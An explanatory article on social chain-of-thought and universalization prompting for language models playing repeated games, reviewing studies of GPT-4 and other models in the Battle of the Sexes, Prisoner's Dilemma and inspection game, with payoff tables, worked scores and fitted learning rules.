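# Prompting language-model agents to predict partners' moves in repeated games

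## Repeated games played by language models, and what the prompts ask for

Social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompts a language model playing a game to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Researchers devised it for repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice for several rounds and see what happened in earlier ones. A related method, universalization, prompts the model to judge an action by what would happen if everyone did it. Researchers have tested universalization mainly in GovSim, a simulation in which a group of model-run agents draws on a shared resource each month. Both methods add a few words to the prompt without retraining the model. Experimenters compare the result with the base model, which here means the same model playing without those words.

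### How a language model plays

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues turned a table of payoffs into sentences of the form "If you choose this option and the other player chooses that one, you win so many points and the other player wins so many." They also told the model that the game had ten rounds, and ended the prompt by asking which option it chose. The model replied with a single token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. Its partner could be a simple hand-written rule, a person or a second language model, which received the same game described from its own side.

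After both players chose, the program added a line to each prompt recording their choices and scores, then sent the longer prompt back for the next round. By round ten, the prompt contained the rules, nine lines of history and the question.

The researchers called the options J and F so that the model could not rely on a famous name or story from its training text. They also reran their main games with other letters, with the options in a different order, and with dollars or coins instead of points. These checks matter because several smaller open models chose whichever option came first in the prompt more than 95% of the time. The researchers left those models out of the main experiments.

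The model can use only the information about earlier rounds that its prompt contains. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a language model as a function without memory, *f*(*p*) → *a*, which takes a prompt, returns an answer and carries nothing over to the next call. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change between rounds. If a model starts taking turns with its partner in round five, it does so because that round's prompt contains the history of the first four. Any reasoning the model wrote in round three is unavailable in round four unless the program copies it into the new prompt.

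A model limited to a one-token answer also can't write anything before it chooses a move. If the prompt asks it to predict its partner's move first, it can write that prediction down, and the prediction is then part of the text from which it generates its choice.

### Two payoff tables

Two games recur in this research. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

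| Battle of the Sexes | Player 2: Football | Player 2: Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player either cooperates or defects.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2: Cooperate | Player 2: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1: Defect** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what it expects the others to do. In the Battle of the Sexes, the best response is to match the other player's choice. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will choose Ballet with probability *p*. Player 1's expected payoff is then 10(1 − *p*) from Football, its favourite, and 7*p* from Ballet, so Ballet is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 10/17, or about 59%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response within a round whatever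 the forecast, because it yields 10 rather than 8 against a cooperator and 5 rather than 0 against a defector.

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other. The Battle of the Sexes has two equilibria in which the players match, both at football or both at the ballet, and the players disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, each player randomizes, choosing its own favourite with probability 10/17. The players then match in only 48% of rounds and average about 4.1 points each, less than either would get by always giving way to the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium, mutual defection, although both players would do better if both cooperated.

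Coordination means choosing actions that fit together, as when both players pick Football. Cooperation means giving up an immediate gain for an outcome that is better for the group, such as taking 8 when 10 was available. Two players can coordinate without cooperating, for example by settling into a stable pattern in which both defect every round.

Repetition ought to help cooperation, since players can reward or punish what their partners did in the previous round. A known final round undermines this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard argument, backward induction. In a ten-round game, no later round remains in which to reward or punish what happens in round ten, so both players defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, and since cooperating then cannot change what happens in round ten, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning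 applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Real people do not follow this reasoning all the way back to the first round. In long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

The argument matters for interpreting the experiments because Akata and colleagues told their models that the game had ten rounds. A model that defected in every round was playing the equilibrium strategy, even if the pair did badly as a result, but it may not have worked through the induction. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, did not change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue. In the Battle of the Sexes, players who take turns have no reason to stop as a known end approaches, because matching is an equilibrium of every round, including the last.

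### Theory of mind and chain-of-thought

Theory of mind is reasoning about what another agent believes, wants or will do. Psychologists often test it in children with a story. In one, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, his mother moves it to a green one while he is out, and the child being tested is asked where Maxi will look. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that in the original study, none of the three- and four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 86% of the oldest group. Language models do well on many such questions, but the stories and their answers are widely available online, and small changes to a story can sharply lower a model's accuracy.

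Games are a different test because a player has to act on what it has worked out. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish "literal" theory of mind, predicting what another agent will do, from "functional" theory of mind, adapting one's own behaviour to that agent. They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. But its own play scored 0.97 points a round below the best possible, about the same shortfall as choosing at random. If it had acted on its predictions, the shortfall would have been 0.05 points. SCoT is meant to close this gap between prediction and play by putting the prediction and the choice in one sequence.

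The name SCoT comes from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that this improves performance on many reasoning problems. In the simplest version, the prompt contains an instruction to reason step by step and no worked examples. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) describes a system that uses this version to display a model's prediction for each round of a game and the reasoning behind it. SCoT requires one of the steps to be a statement about the other player, while ordinary chain-of-thought lets the model choose what the steps are about.

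That difference is hard to isolate in an experiment, because any extra writing can change how a model plays. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model play 121 single-round games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the model gave only the label of its choice, it cooperated almost at random. When the researchers had it reason through the game in steps and used a second model to filter out illogical answers, its pattern of cooperation came to resemble that of human players. A gain under SCoT could likewise come partly from the chance to reason, and a comparison with a one-token answer cannot separate that effect from the effect of predicting the partner's move.

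More reasoning is not always better. Van Duijn and colleagues cite work by Gong and colleagues in which accuracy on theory-of-mind tests tended to fall as the reasoning grew longer. Many newer models also reason before answering whether or not the prompt tells them to. For this reason, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, gave the SCoT prompt to three models but withheld it from GPT-5. The condition without the prompt is therefore not the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.

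### Three different instructions

Papers on this subject use several instructions that sound alike. They call for different things from the model, and they can recommend opposite actions.

Under the SCoT instruction, the model predicts its partner's next move every round, based on that particular partner's record. It gives either one action, J or F, or a probability for each. The prediction is easy to score because the partner's actual move comes moments later.

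A prompt can ask the model to work out its partner's strategy and state it as a rule, such as "alternates between the two options" or "repeats a choice that won and switches after a loss". A rule covers situations that have not yet arisen, including how the partner would react if the player changed its own behaviour, but it is harder to verify because more than one rule can fit the same moves. Suppose player 2 has gone Ballet, Football, Ballet while player 1 has gone Football, Ballet, Football. Player 2 may be alternating, or it may be copying player 1's move from the previous round. Both rules predict that player 2 will choose Football in round 4. Their predictions for round 5 differ only if player 1 repeats Football in round 4.

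Some prompts combine these two tasks. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, studied a 50-round game of hide-and-seek in which the seeker wins by matching the other player's choice and the hider by avoiding it. In one version the model had to fill in the opponent's likely strategy, then the opponent's next action, then the best action for its own role, and finally its move. They describe play as a chain:

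history → forecast → best response → action → payoff

A SCoT prompt asks the model to state its forecast of the partner's move. Asking for the partner's strategy as well adds a step between the history of play and the forecast. With either prompt, a model may still forecast correctly but choose the wrong reply, or write down a sound reply and then make a different move. As Xie and colleagues point out, writing a prediction before a move does not establish that the prediction caused the move.

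**Universalization** means considering what would happen to the group if every member took the same action. It doesn't require predicting a partner's moves or using the partner's record. In GovSim, the model doesn't even have to work out the consequence, because the researchers add a sentence stating it to the agents' memory.

Imagining that everyone acts alike is very different from predicting a partner's move. A player who does this looks only at the cells of the payoff table where both players make the same choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, those cells give 8 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so the exercise favours cooperation even against a partner who has defected nine times in a row. In the Battle of the Sexes, where a player needs to predict the partner's actual move, the exercise can backfire. Player 1 compares 10 for Football with 7 for Ballet and picks Football. Player 2, whose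 payoffs are reversed, picks Ballet, and both get nothing.

### Own score, joint score and rate of success

Studies also differ in what they count as an improvement. A player's own score is the sum of its payoffs over all the rounds. The joint score adds both players' totals. The rate of matching, or of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, is the share of rounds in which the pair reached that outcome. Worked out from the two payoff tables, ten rounds of some simple patterns give these results:

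| Pattern over ten rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Joint score | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes: both always choose Football | 100 | 70 | 170 | 100% matching |
| Battle of the Sexes: both alternate in step | 85 | 85 | 170 | 100% matching |
| Battle of the Sexes: player 1 always chooses Football, player 2 alternates | 50 | 35 | 85 | 50% matching |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both always cooperate | 80 | 80 | 160 | 100% mutual cooperation |
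| Prisoner's Dilemma: player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% mutual cooperation |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both always defect | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0% mutual cooperation |

With these payoffs, the joint score and the rate carry the same information. Each match in the Battle of the Sexes adds 17 points to the joint score, and each round of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma adds 6 to a floor of 100. Neither measure shows how the players divided the points. A pair that matches in every round of the Battle of the Sexes can split the total evenly or 100 to 70. A joint score of 100 in the Prisoner's Dilemma can come from two players who both defect or from one player exploiting the other.

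A model's own score can improve while the other two measures get worse. Akata and colleagues first ranked their models by the points each earned as a share of the most it could have earned if both players had acted entirely in its favour. GPT-4 came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma family of games, with 0.871. The researchers attribute its success largely to defection, which counts as a failing when models are judged by mutual cooperation.

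It also matters whose score a study reports. When the same researchers had 195 people play against GPT-4 with and without SCoT, they compared the people's average scores. A higher average means that the model had become a better partner for them, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma can lower the model's own score.

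## Asking for a prediction before a choice in the Battle of the Sexes

In a preprint from May 2023, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, played the Battle of the Sexes poorly against a partner that alternated between the two options. It played better when they had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. Their 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* named this method SCoT and added a trial with human players.

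Before studying this game closely, the researchers ran 1,224 ten-round games between language models and sorted them into six families by payoff structure. GPT-4 earned 99% of its best possible score in win-win games, where one outcome suits both players, and 80% in "biased" games, the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. The lower figure is only weak evidence of bad play. Two players in the Battle of the Sexes can't both have their favourite evening, so with the payoffs given earlier, their shares of the best possible score cannot average more than 85%. The researchers had to look at the game round by round to see what was going wrong.

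### GPT-4 against a partner that takes turns

People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns, choosing football one time and ballet the next. Akata and colleagues wrote a short program, the alternator, that imitates this pattern. It starts with the option its partner prefers and then switches every round, whatever the partner does. When GPT-4 was player 1, who prefers football, the alternator chose football in odd rounds and ballet in even ones.

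GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds against a partner that alternated between the two options. Their choices matched in five rounds, which gave GPT-4 50 points and its partner 35. If GPT-4 had alternated as well, each would have earned 85. GPT-4 was just as inflexible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once, but there this raised its score.

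Player 1 should choose ballet only when the chance that its partner will do so exceeds about 59%. Always choosing football is therefore right against a partner that tosses a coin, since football earns 5 points a round on average and ballet earns 3.5. A player that tracks only how often its partner has chosen each option should also stay with football against the alternator, which picks ballet half the time too. Football is wrong in the even rounds because of the order of the alternator's moves, so it matters a great deal whether GPT-4 could recognize that order.

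The failure did not depend on the wording of the game. GPT-4 matched the alternator in exactly half the rounds with every reported combination of labels and units. It also failed to alternate when the researchers described the game as a cooking competition or as a collaborative project. They then changed the payoffs in steps, from a game in which GPT-4 preferred football to one in which it preferred ballet. GPT-4 did not alternate in any of these games and instead repeated whichever option gave it the higher payoff.

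### Predicting the pattern without acting on it

Akata and colleagues ran two tests to find out whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern. In the player test, they had GPT-4 predict the other player's next move each round while it played. Its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards. In the observer test, they showed GPT-4 its earlier game with the alternator, presented as a game between two other players, and had it predict player 2's next move. It predicted correctly from round 3.

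Round 3 is about the earliest that anyone could recognize the partner's alternation. By then the partner has chosen football once and ballet once, which might be the start of an alternation or of many other sequences. By round 5 the partner has completed two full cycles.

GPT-4 would have earned more points by acting on these predictions. In rounds 6, 8 and 10 the alternator chose ballet, as GPT-4 predicted in the player test. GPT-4 chose football in those rounds and scored nothing. Choosing ballet would have earned it 7 points each time, or 21 in all. With the observer's predictions, it could also have chosen ballet in round 4, for a total gain of 28 points.

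Riemer and colleagues measured the same kind of gap in rock-paper-scissors. GPT-4 predicted its partner's moves because the researchers asked it to. In the original game, where it answered with one token, it may never have formed a prediction, so the tests don't show that it predicted its partner's move there and failed to use the prediction.

The difference between round 3 and round 5 is harder to interpret. Akata and colleagues compare it with findings that some autistic children do better when a social situation is presented in a non-social form. But the observer's task is also easier because it has no payoffs of its own. A gap of two rounds in one short game is also weak evidence.

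### The two steps of the prompt

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, describes SCoT as two linked prompts. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The program sends the model the rules and the record of earlier rounds, and has it predict the other player's next move.
2. The model gives its prediction.
3. The program sends a follow-up question, in which the model has to choose the best action for itself given that prediction.
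4. The model chooses J or F, and the program adds both players' choices and scores to the record.

The follow-up question shows the model the prediction and tells it what to use the prediction for. The base model gets neither, so comparing the two conditions measures the combined effect of the prediction and the instruction.

Akata and colleagues also describe the method more broadly, as having the model imagine the possible actions and their outcomes before it decides. They took the idea partly from training programmes for autistic children, which include similar questions. Imagining outcomes differs from predicting a move. A model could go through all four cells of the payoff table, find that matching always beats not matching, and become more likely to give way without predicting what this particular partner will do next.

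If the model predicts with a single letter, it has hardly any room for general reasoning, so any change in play most likely comes from the content of the prediction, but if it writes several sentences, the extra reasoning could be the cause.

In Kang's mathematical version of SCoT, the player finds the partner's most likely move, treats it as certain and plays the best response. This choice can differ from the one that maximizes expected payoff. Suppose player 1, who prefers football, thinks the partner has a 55% chance of choosing ballet. The SCoT rule has player 1 choose ballet, for an expected 3.85 points, but football would give 4.5. For any probability of ballet between 50% and 59%, the rule picks ballet even though football has the higher expected payoff. The difference disappears against an alternator whose pattern the player has recognized, because the forecast is then close to certain.

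### Results against the alternator

With SCoT, GPT-4 alternated from round 5 onwards and matched the alternator in 80% of rounds instead of 50%. It chose football in 70% of them. Together these figures fix the sequence of play:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternator | F | B | F | B | F | B | F | B | F | B |
| GPT-4, base | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F |
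| GPT-4 with SCoT | F | F | F | F | F | B | F | B | F | B |

(F is football and B is ballet.)

The table also clears up a small discrepancy about when the alternation began, which Akata and colleagues put at round 6 in the preprint and round 5 in the article. GPT-4 chose football in round 5 both with and without the prompt, so its choices in the two conditions first differed in round 6.

With SCoT, the players matched on football five times and on ballet three times, which gives GPT-4 50 + 21 = 71 points and the alternator 35 + 30 = 65. The table below compares GPT-4's score with what it would have earned by acting on the observer's predictions or by alternating perfectly.

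| GPT-4's play | Matching | GPT-4 | Alternator | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: football every round | 50% | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| SCoT: alternates from round 5 | 80% | 71 | 65 | 136 |
| Hypothetical: alternates from round 3 | 90% | 78 | 75 | 153 |
| Hypothetical: alternates from round 1 | 100% | 85 | 85 | 170 |

The gain of 21 points equals what GPT-4 had lost in the player test by not acting on its own predictions. With the prompt, correct predictions and correct play begin in the same round. This is the best evidence in the study that the prompt works by connecting predictions to play. GPT-4 still lost only rounds 2 and 4, before its predictions as a player became reliable.

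Taking turns with the alternator is easier than taking turns with a person. The alternator never reacts to its partner, so GPT-4 only has to follow a fixed pattern, not help establish one. Real turn-takers also need some way of getting back in step, which the alternator lacks. When the researchers paired it with a copy of itself, each opened with the other's favourite, and the two failed to match in all ten rounds.

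### Results against other partners

Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 play with the other models and with two programs that each made the same choice every round. GPT-4 played both as Player 1 and as Player 2, who prefers ballet. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which both players made the same choice. It groups Llama 2 and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, with the program that always chose football, because they also chose football in every round.

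| Partner | GPT-4 as player 1, base | GPT-4 as player 1, SCoT | GPT-4 as player 2, base | GPT-4 as player 2, SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ballet | 60 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Always football (three partners) | 100 | 100 | 0 to 10 | 100 |
| Alternator | 50 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Claude 2 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| text-davinci-003 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| GPT-4, base | 60 | 90 | 60 | 100 |

GPT-4 improved most against partners that always made the same choice. As player 2, base GPT-4 never matched a program that always chose football, so both players scored zero. With SCoT, it matched the program in all ten rounds and scored 70 points to the program's 100. As player 1 against a program that always chose ballet, GPT-4 went from 42 points to 63 with SCoT, and its partner went from 60 to 90.

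In both cases GPT-4 gained by giving way, but its partner scored higher. This follows from the method, because a player that predicts the next move and matches it will go along with a stubborn partner every round. It has no reason to hold out for its own favourite in the hope that the partner will start taking turns, since holding out loses points now and can gain them only later. When both players used SCoT, they chose football in all ten rounds and scored 100 and 70. They matched even in round 1, when neither had any earlier moves to predict from. Both players' rules listed football first, which may explain their agreement better than prediction does.

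SCoT lowered matching from 50% to 30% when GPT-4 was player 2 and the alternator was player 1. GPT-4's score also fell, because three matches are worth at most 30 points to it and five are worth at least 35. The researchers do not discuss this result, but one possible explanation is that GPT-4 expected the alternator to repeat its last move. A player with that expectation does well against a partner that never changes its move, as GPT-4 did here, and badly against one that changes every round. The rise from 50% to 80% that the researchers emphasize holds for only one of the two seats.

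All the percentages are multiples of ten, as they would be if each came from a single ten-round game. Results can vary slightly between identical games, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes the model give its most probable answer every time. Three partners always chose football, so base GPT-4 played in effect the same game against each, but as player 2 it matched two of them in no rounds and the third in one. A ten-point difference in the table could be noise of this kind. The fall from 50% to 30% is larger, but it comes from one pairing.

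### The trial with 195 people

The human trial is a stronger test because it involves many partners who could respond to the model's moves. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and randomly assigned each to play against base GPT-4 or GPT-4 with SCoT. Each person played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma against their assigned version. The order of the games was random, and the program cleared the model's record between them. Participants had to pass a comprehension test first and had 20 seconds for each choice. They earned £3 plus a bonus of up to £2 that depended on their points.

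Every opponent was GPT-4, but the researchers told participants that they might be playing a person or an artificial agent. After each game the participants guessed which kind they had faced.

| Outcome | Game | Estimated effect of SCoT | 95% interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' average score | Battle of the Sexes | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 | 80.6 |
| Participants' average score | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 | 0.2 |
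| Matching | Battle of the Sexes | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 | 13.4 |
| Mutual cooperation | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 6.5 |
| Participant guessed "human" | Both | 0.54 | 0.05 to 0.42, as printed | 17.6 |

A Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit a difference between the two conditions than no difference. The estimates are regression coefficients, not percentage-point changes. If the 0.33 for matching is a change in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, and the two conditions are coded as 0 and 1, it would raise a pair's matching rate from 50% to about 58%. That is much smaller than the change from 50% to 80% against the alternator.

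People who played the Battle of the Sexes against the SCoT version matched its choice more often and scored more points. These scores are the participants' own, so they don't measure how much the model gained. It would have gained at least 7 points from each extra match, but lost 3 whenever a match moved from its favourite option to the participant's. GPT-4 readily gave way to stubborn programs, so people may well have benefited more than the model did.

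In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores did not change detectably. The Bayes factor of 0.2 means that the data are about five times more likely if scores did not differ than if they did. Cooperation could rise without raising scores because a participant gains 3 points when a round changes from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but loses 2 when it changes from exploiting a cooperative model to cooperating with it. If both kinds of change occurred, they could largely cancel out.

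It is more puzzling that cooperation rose at all, because a model that predicted a move and then chose the best reply to it would always defect. Either something else in the prompt raised cooperation, perhaps the broader exercise of imagining outcomes, or the participants reacted to differences in the model's earlier moves.

The interval for the participants' guesses can't be right. In the typeset proof of the article it runs from 0.05 to 0.42, which excludes the estimate of 0.54. The same interval appears in the text and in the figure caption, and it is identical to the one for mutual cooperation, so someone probably copied it by mistake. The reported *z* value of 8.31 implies a standard error of about 0.065 and an interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.67. But the *z* value is itself a little suspicious, because it is more than twice the 3.59 reported for matching, while the Bayes factors, 17.6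 and 13.4, are close together. The direction of the effect seems clear, but its precision seems uncertain.

### What the comparison leaves open

The trial shows that the complete SCoT procedure changed how GPT-4 and its human partners played the Battle of the Sexes, but not which part of the procedure was responsible. Compared with the base model, GPT-4 with SCoT answered an extra question, wrote more text, made a statement about its partner and was told to act on that statement. Akata and colleagues report no condition in which the model wrote as much about something else, such as the rules or its own past choices.

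Two other conditions would have helped explain the benefit. The researchers could have given GPT-4 a correct prediction instead of asking for one. If it then alternated, the benefit would come from having the information in the prompt at the right moment. They could also have given it a wrong prediction, which should cause a mismatch if the model uses the prediction but not if it benefits only from extra reasoning.

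GPT-4 began alternating just when its predictions became correct, which suggests but doesn't prove that predicting caused the alternation. A model that wrote freely about the game might notice the same pattern after the same number of rounds, without being told to think about its partner.

The robustness checks tested only GPT-4 without SCoT, which remained stubborn under many labels and cover stories. The researchers do not report results for SCoT under those variations, or with the prediction question phrased differently. They chose SCoT for the human trial because it had changed the model's behaviour most reliably in their simulations. That was a sensible way to choose, but the trial did not compare SCoT with other prompts.

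Running the simulations at temperature zero may also have exaggerated both GPT-4's failure and the improvement from asking for a prediction. At that setting, a model that gives football a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both choose football every time. GPT-4's ten identical choices could therefore reflect only a weak preference, which a small change to the prompt could reverse. The article gives the option chosen in each round but not the probabilities, so readers cannot tell how strongly GPT-4 preferred football.

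The models date from 2022 and 2023, and the main results are for GPT-4 alone. Current models are far more capable and may not have the failure that SCoT was meant to correct.

### A later test in the same game

Later work has tried SCoT on newer models. Sohail and colleagues found that it raised average payoffs in the inspection game. Kang tested it in the Battle of the Sexes with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from 2026, playing against a copy of itself. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Kang ran 20 games in each condition and scored rounds 190 to 200.

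The base model in this experiment answered with its built-in reasoning switched off, much as GPT-4 had answered with one token. It still matched its copy in 100% of the scored rounds, as did the SCoT version, so the prompt had no failure to correct. Base GPT-4 had matched its own copy in only 60% of rounds, but the comparison isn't a fair measure of progress because Qwen had almost 190 rounds to settle down and all of Kang's prompts listed strategies the opponent might be using. Kang did not test Qwen against an alternator, so it is unknown whether it would have repeated GPT-4's original mistake.

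Kang had expected SCoT pairs to match, and gives a proof for this case. If both players use the SCoT rule and their predictions eventually become accurate, each player's move from then on is a best response to the other's actual move, so in the Battle of the Sexes they must match. The proof does not determine which option they match on, how they divide the points, or how many rounds pass before they match consistently.

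In a second, more demanding experiment, the prompt described a particular cooperative pattern that each player was to expect the other to follow. Base and SCoT pairs followed the pattern in 0% of the scored rounds, while pairs using a third method followed it in 100%. In this method, the model guesses its partner's overall strategy, and a program simulates how each of the model's own possible strategies would fare over the coming rounds. Kang concludes that predicting one move ahead is not enough to sustain a pattern that depends on future rewards.

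That conclusion needs some care for the Battle of the Sexes. Kang lists two kinds of cooperative pattern for this game, turn-taking and staying on one option. In a further version of the experiment, where players had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, the SCoT pairs matched each other in every scored round but never chose the option the pattern prescribed. This score of zero is a clue to which kind of pattern was prescribed. A pair that had settled on one option would coincide with a turn-taking pattern about half the time. A pair that always matched could score zero only by taking turns exactly out of step with the pattern, or by settling on one option when the pattern called for the other.

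The simpler explanation is that the SCoT pairs settled on the other option. If so, they coordinated perfectly but ignored the suggestion about which option to choose. The SCoT rule would keep them there because, once both players have chosen the same option for many rounds, each predicts that the other will choose it again, and a player who switched alone would get nothing.

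## Whether the prompt makes models track their opponent

Sohail and colleagues had language models play the inspection game with and without SCoT. The players' interests in this game are opposed, and a player who becomes predictable loses, whereas two players in the Battle of the Sexes can settle on one option and do well without thinking about each other again. The researchers then fitted mathematical learning rules to the models' choices to find out whether the prompt made the models track their opponent.

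### The inspection game

An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses at the same time whether to inspect. These are the employee's payoffs:

| Employee's payoff | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee works** | 50 | 0 |
| **Employee shirks** | 0 | 50 |

The employer scores whenever the employee gets nothing. Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, a study of people playing the same game.

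No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the employee always shirks, the employer should inspect. The employee should then work, the employer should stop inspecting, and the employee should go back to shirking. In equilibrium, each player therefore chooses at random, with probabilities the other cannot exploit.

An employee who tosses a coin wins half the trials whatever the employer does, for an average of 25 points. To score more, the employee has to exploit a pattern in the employer's choices. An employee who scores less is usually choosing predictably.

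The language models always played the employee, for 150 trials. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's choices, allowed for the effect of its own choices on the employee, and added some randomness. Hsieh and colleagues, who used the same algorithm, took its settings from the average play of people in an earlier experiment. Each prompt contained the rules, the payoffs (in cents instead of points) and the last ten trials.

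Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-4.1 each played about 50 games with the normal prompt and 50 with SCoT. GPT-5 played 100 games with the normal prompt only. For comparison, 67 people played against the same algorithm, believing it was a person. They had to remember earlier trials, which the language models could read in the prompt.

### Higher payoffs, but not always better predictions

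| Player | Mean payoff per trial, normal prompt | Mean payoff per trial, SCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| People | 27.3 | not applicable |

SCoT raised the payoffs of all three models that received it by 7 to 9 points a trial. GPT-4.1 with SCoT and GPT-5 without it did about as well as people, with no statistically significant difference.

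Under the normal prompt, choosing at random would have done better than Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1. DeepSeek worked in 1% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 5%. They shirked in the rest, and the employer learned to inspect. GPT-4 had shown the same rigidity in the Battle of the Sexes when it chose football ten times in a row. With SCoT, DeepSeek changed its choice from one trial to the next 39% of the time, up from less than 1%, and GPT-4.1 did so 70% of the time, up from 4%.

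A model can become harder to predict without getting better at predicting its opponent's moves. With SCoT, Gemini still scored 2.6 points less than it would have by tossing a coin, DeepSeek scored about the same as a coin toss, and GPT-4.1 scored 2.8 points more. Switching moves at random could have produced 6.5 points of GPT-4.1's 9.3-point improvement and all of the improvement in the other two models.

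The models' stated predictions fit this reading. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice correctly significantly more often than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini was right significantly less often than chance. If the models, playing as employee, always acted on their predictions, they won exactly when they predicted correctly, so their payoffs imply accuracy rates of roughly 56% for GPT-4.1, 50% for DeepSeek and 45% for Gemini. Gemini could fall below 50% because the employer was also trying to outguess it.

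Sohail and colleagues attribute the higher payoffs to better reasoning about the opponent's actions. That may partly explain the result for GPT-4.1, but it is hard to accept for DeepSeek and Gemini, whose predictions were no better than guesses. The prompt probably helped those two mainly by stopping them from shirking every time.

Even where the improvement does come from prediction, it shows only that SCoT can make a model a stronger competitor. The employee and the employer never score in the same trial, so every extra win for the model was a loss for its opponent. This result gives no reason to expect that SCoT would make a model a better partner.

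### Three rules for learning during the game

Sohail and colleagues fitted three learning rules to the choices. Each rule updates a number after every trial and uses it to set the probability of working on the next trial.

**Reinforcement learning** ignores the opponent. The player learns the value of each action from its own payoffs. If it works and receives a payoff *R*, it updates the value of working, *V*, as follows:

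*V* ← *V* + *η*(*R* − *V*)

The learning rate *η*, between 0 and 1, sets how far one trial moves the estimate.

**Fictitious play** estimates the opponent's habits. The player keeps an estimate *P* of the probability that the employer will not inspect, and updates it after seeing what the employer did:

*P* ← *P* + *η*(*x* − *P*)

Here *x* is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did. Working is worth 50 − 100*P* points more than shirking, so the player should work when *P* is below one half.

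**Influence play** also allows for the effect of the player's own move on the opponent. An employer who has just seen the employee work will expect more work, and so has less reason to inspect. The rule adds a term for this:

*P* ← *P* + *η*(*x* − *P*) + *κ*(*y* − *Q*)

In the new term, *y* is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if it shirked, and *Q* is how often the employee thinks the employer expects it to work. The weight *κ* sets how much the term counts. When *κ* is zero, influence play becomes fictitious play. Hampton and colleagues developed the rule in 2008. According to *The social brain*, a 2010 review, it described people's choices in the inspection game better than the two simpler rules did.

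The player can't observe *Q*, so the rule works it out backwards from *P*:

*Q* = 1/5 − (1/5*β*) ln((1 − *P*)/*P*)

The constant *β* describes how consistently the employer picks the better option. When *P* is 0.5, the logarithm is zero and *Q* is 0.2 for any *β*.

Suppose the employee works, the employer inspects, and the employee earns 50 points. Before this trial *P* was 0.5 and the employee valued both actions at 25. With *η* = 0.3 and *κ* = 0.3, the rules give:

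| Rule | Update | Next choice it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | *V* = 25 + 0.3(50 − 25) = 32.5, against 25 for shirking | Work |
| Fictitious play | *P* = 0.5 + 0.3(0 − 0.5) = 0.35, so working is worth 15 points more | Work |
| Influence play | *P* = 0.35 + 0.3(1 − 0.2) = 0.59, so working is worth 9 points less | Shirk |

Under influence play, working makes shirking more attractive on the next trial, and vice versa. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treat frequent alternation between the two as the sign of this kind of play. The effect depends on the size of *κ*. With *κ* = 0.1, *P* would be 0.43 and the player would still lean towards working.

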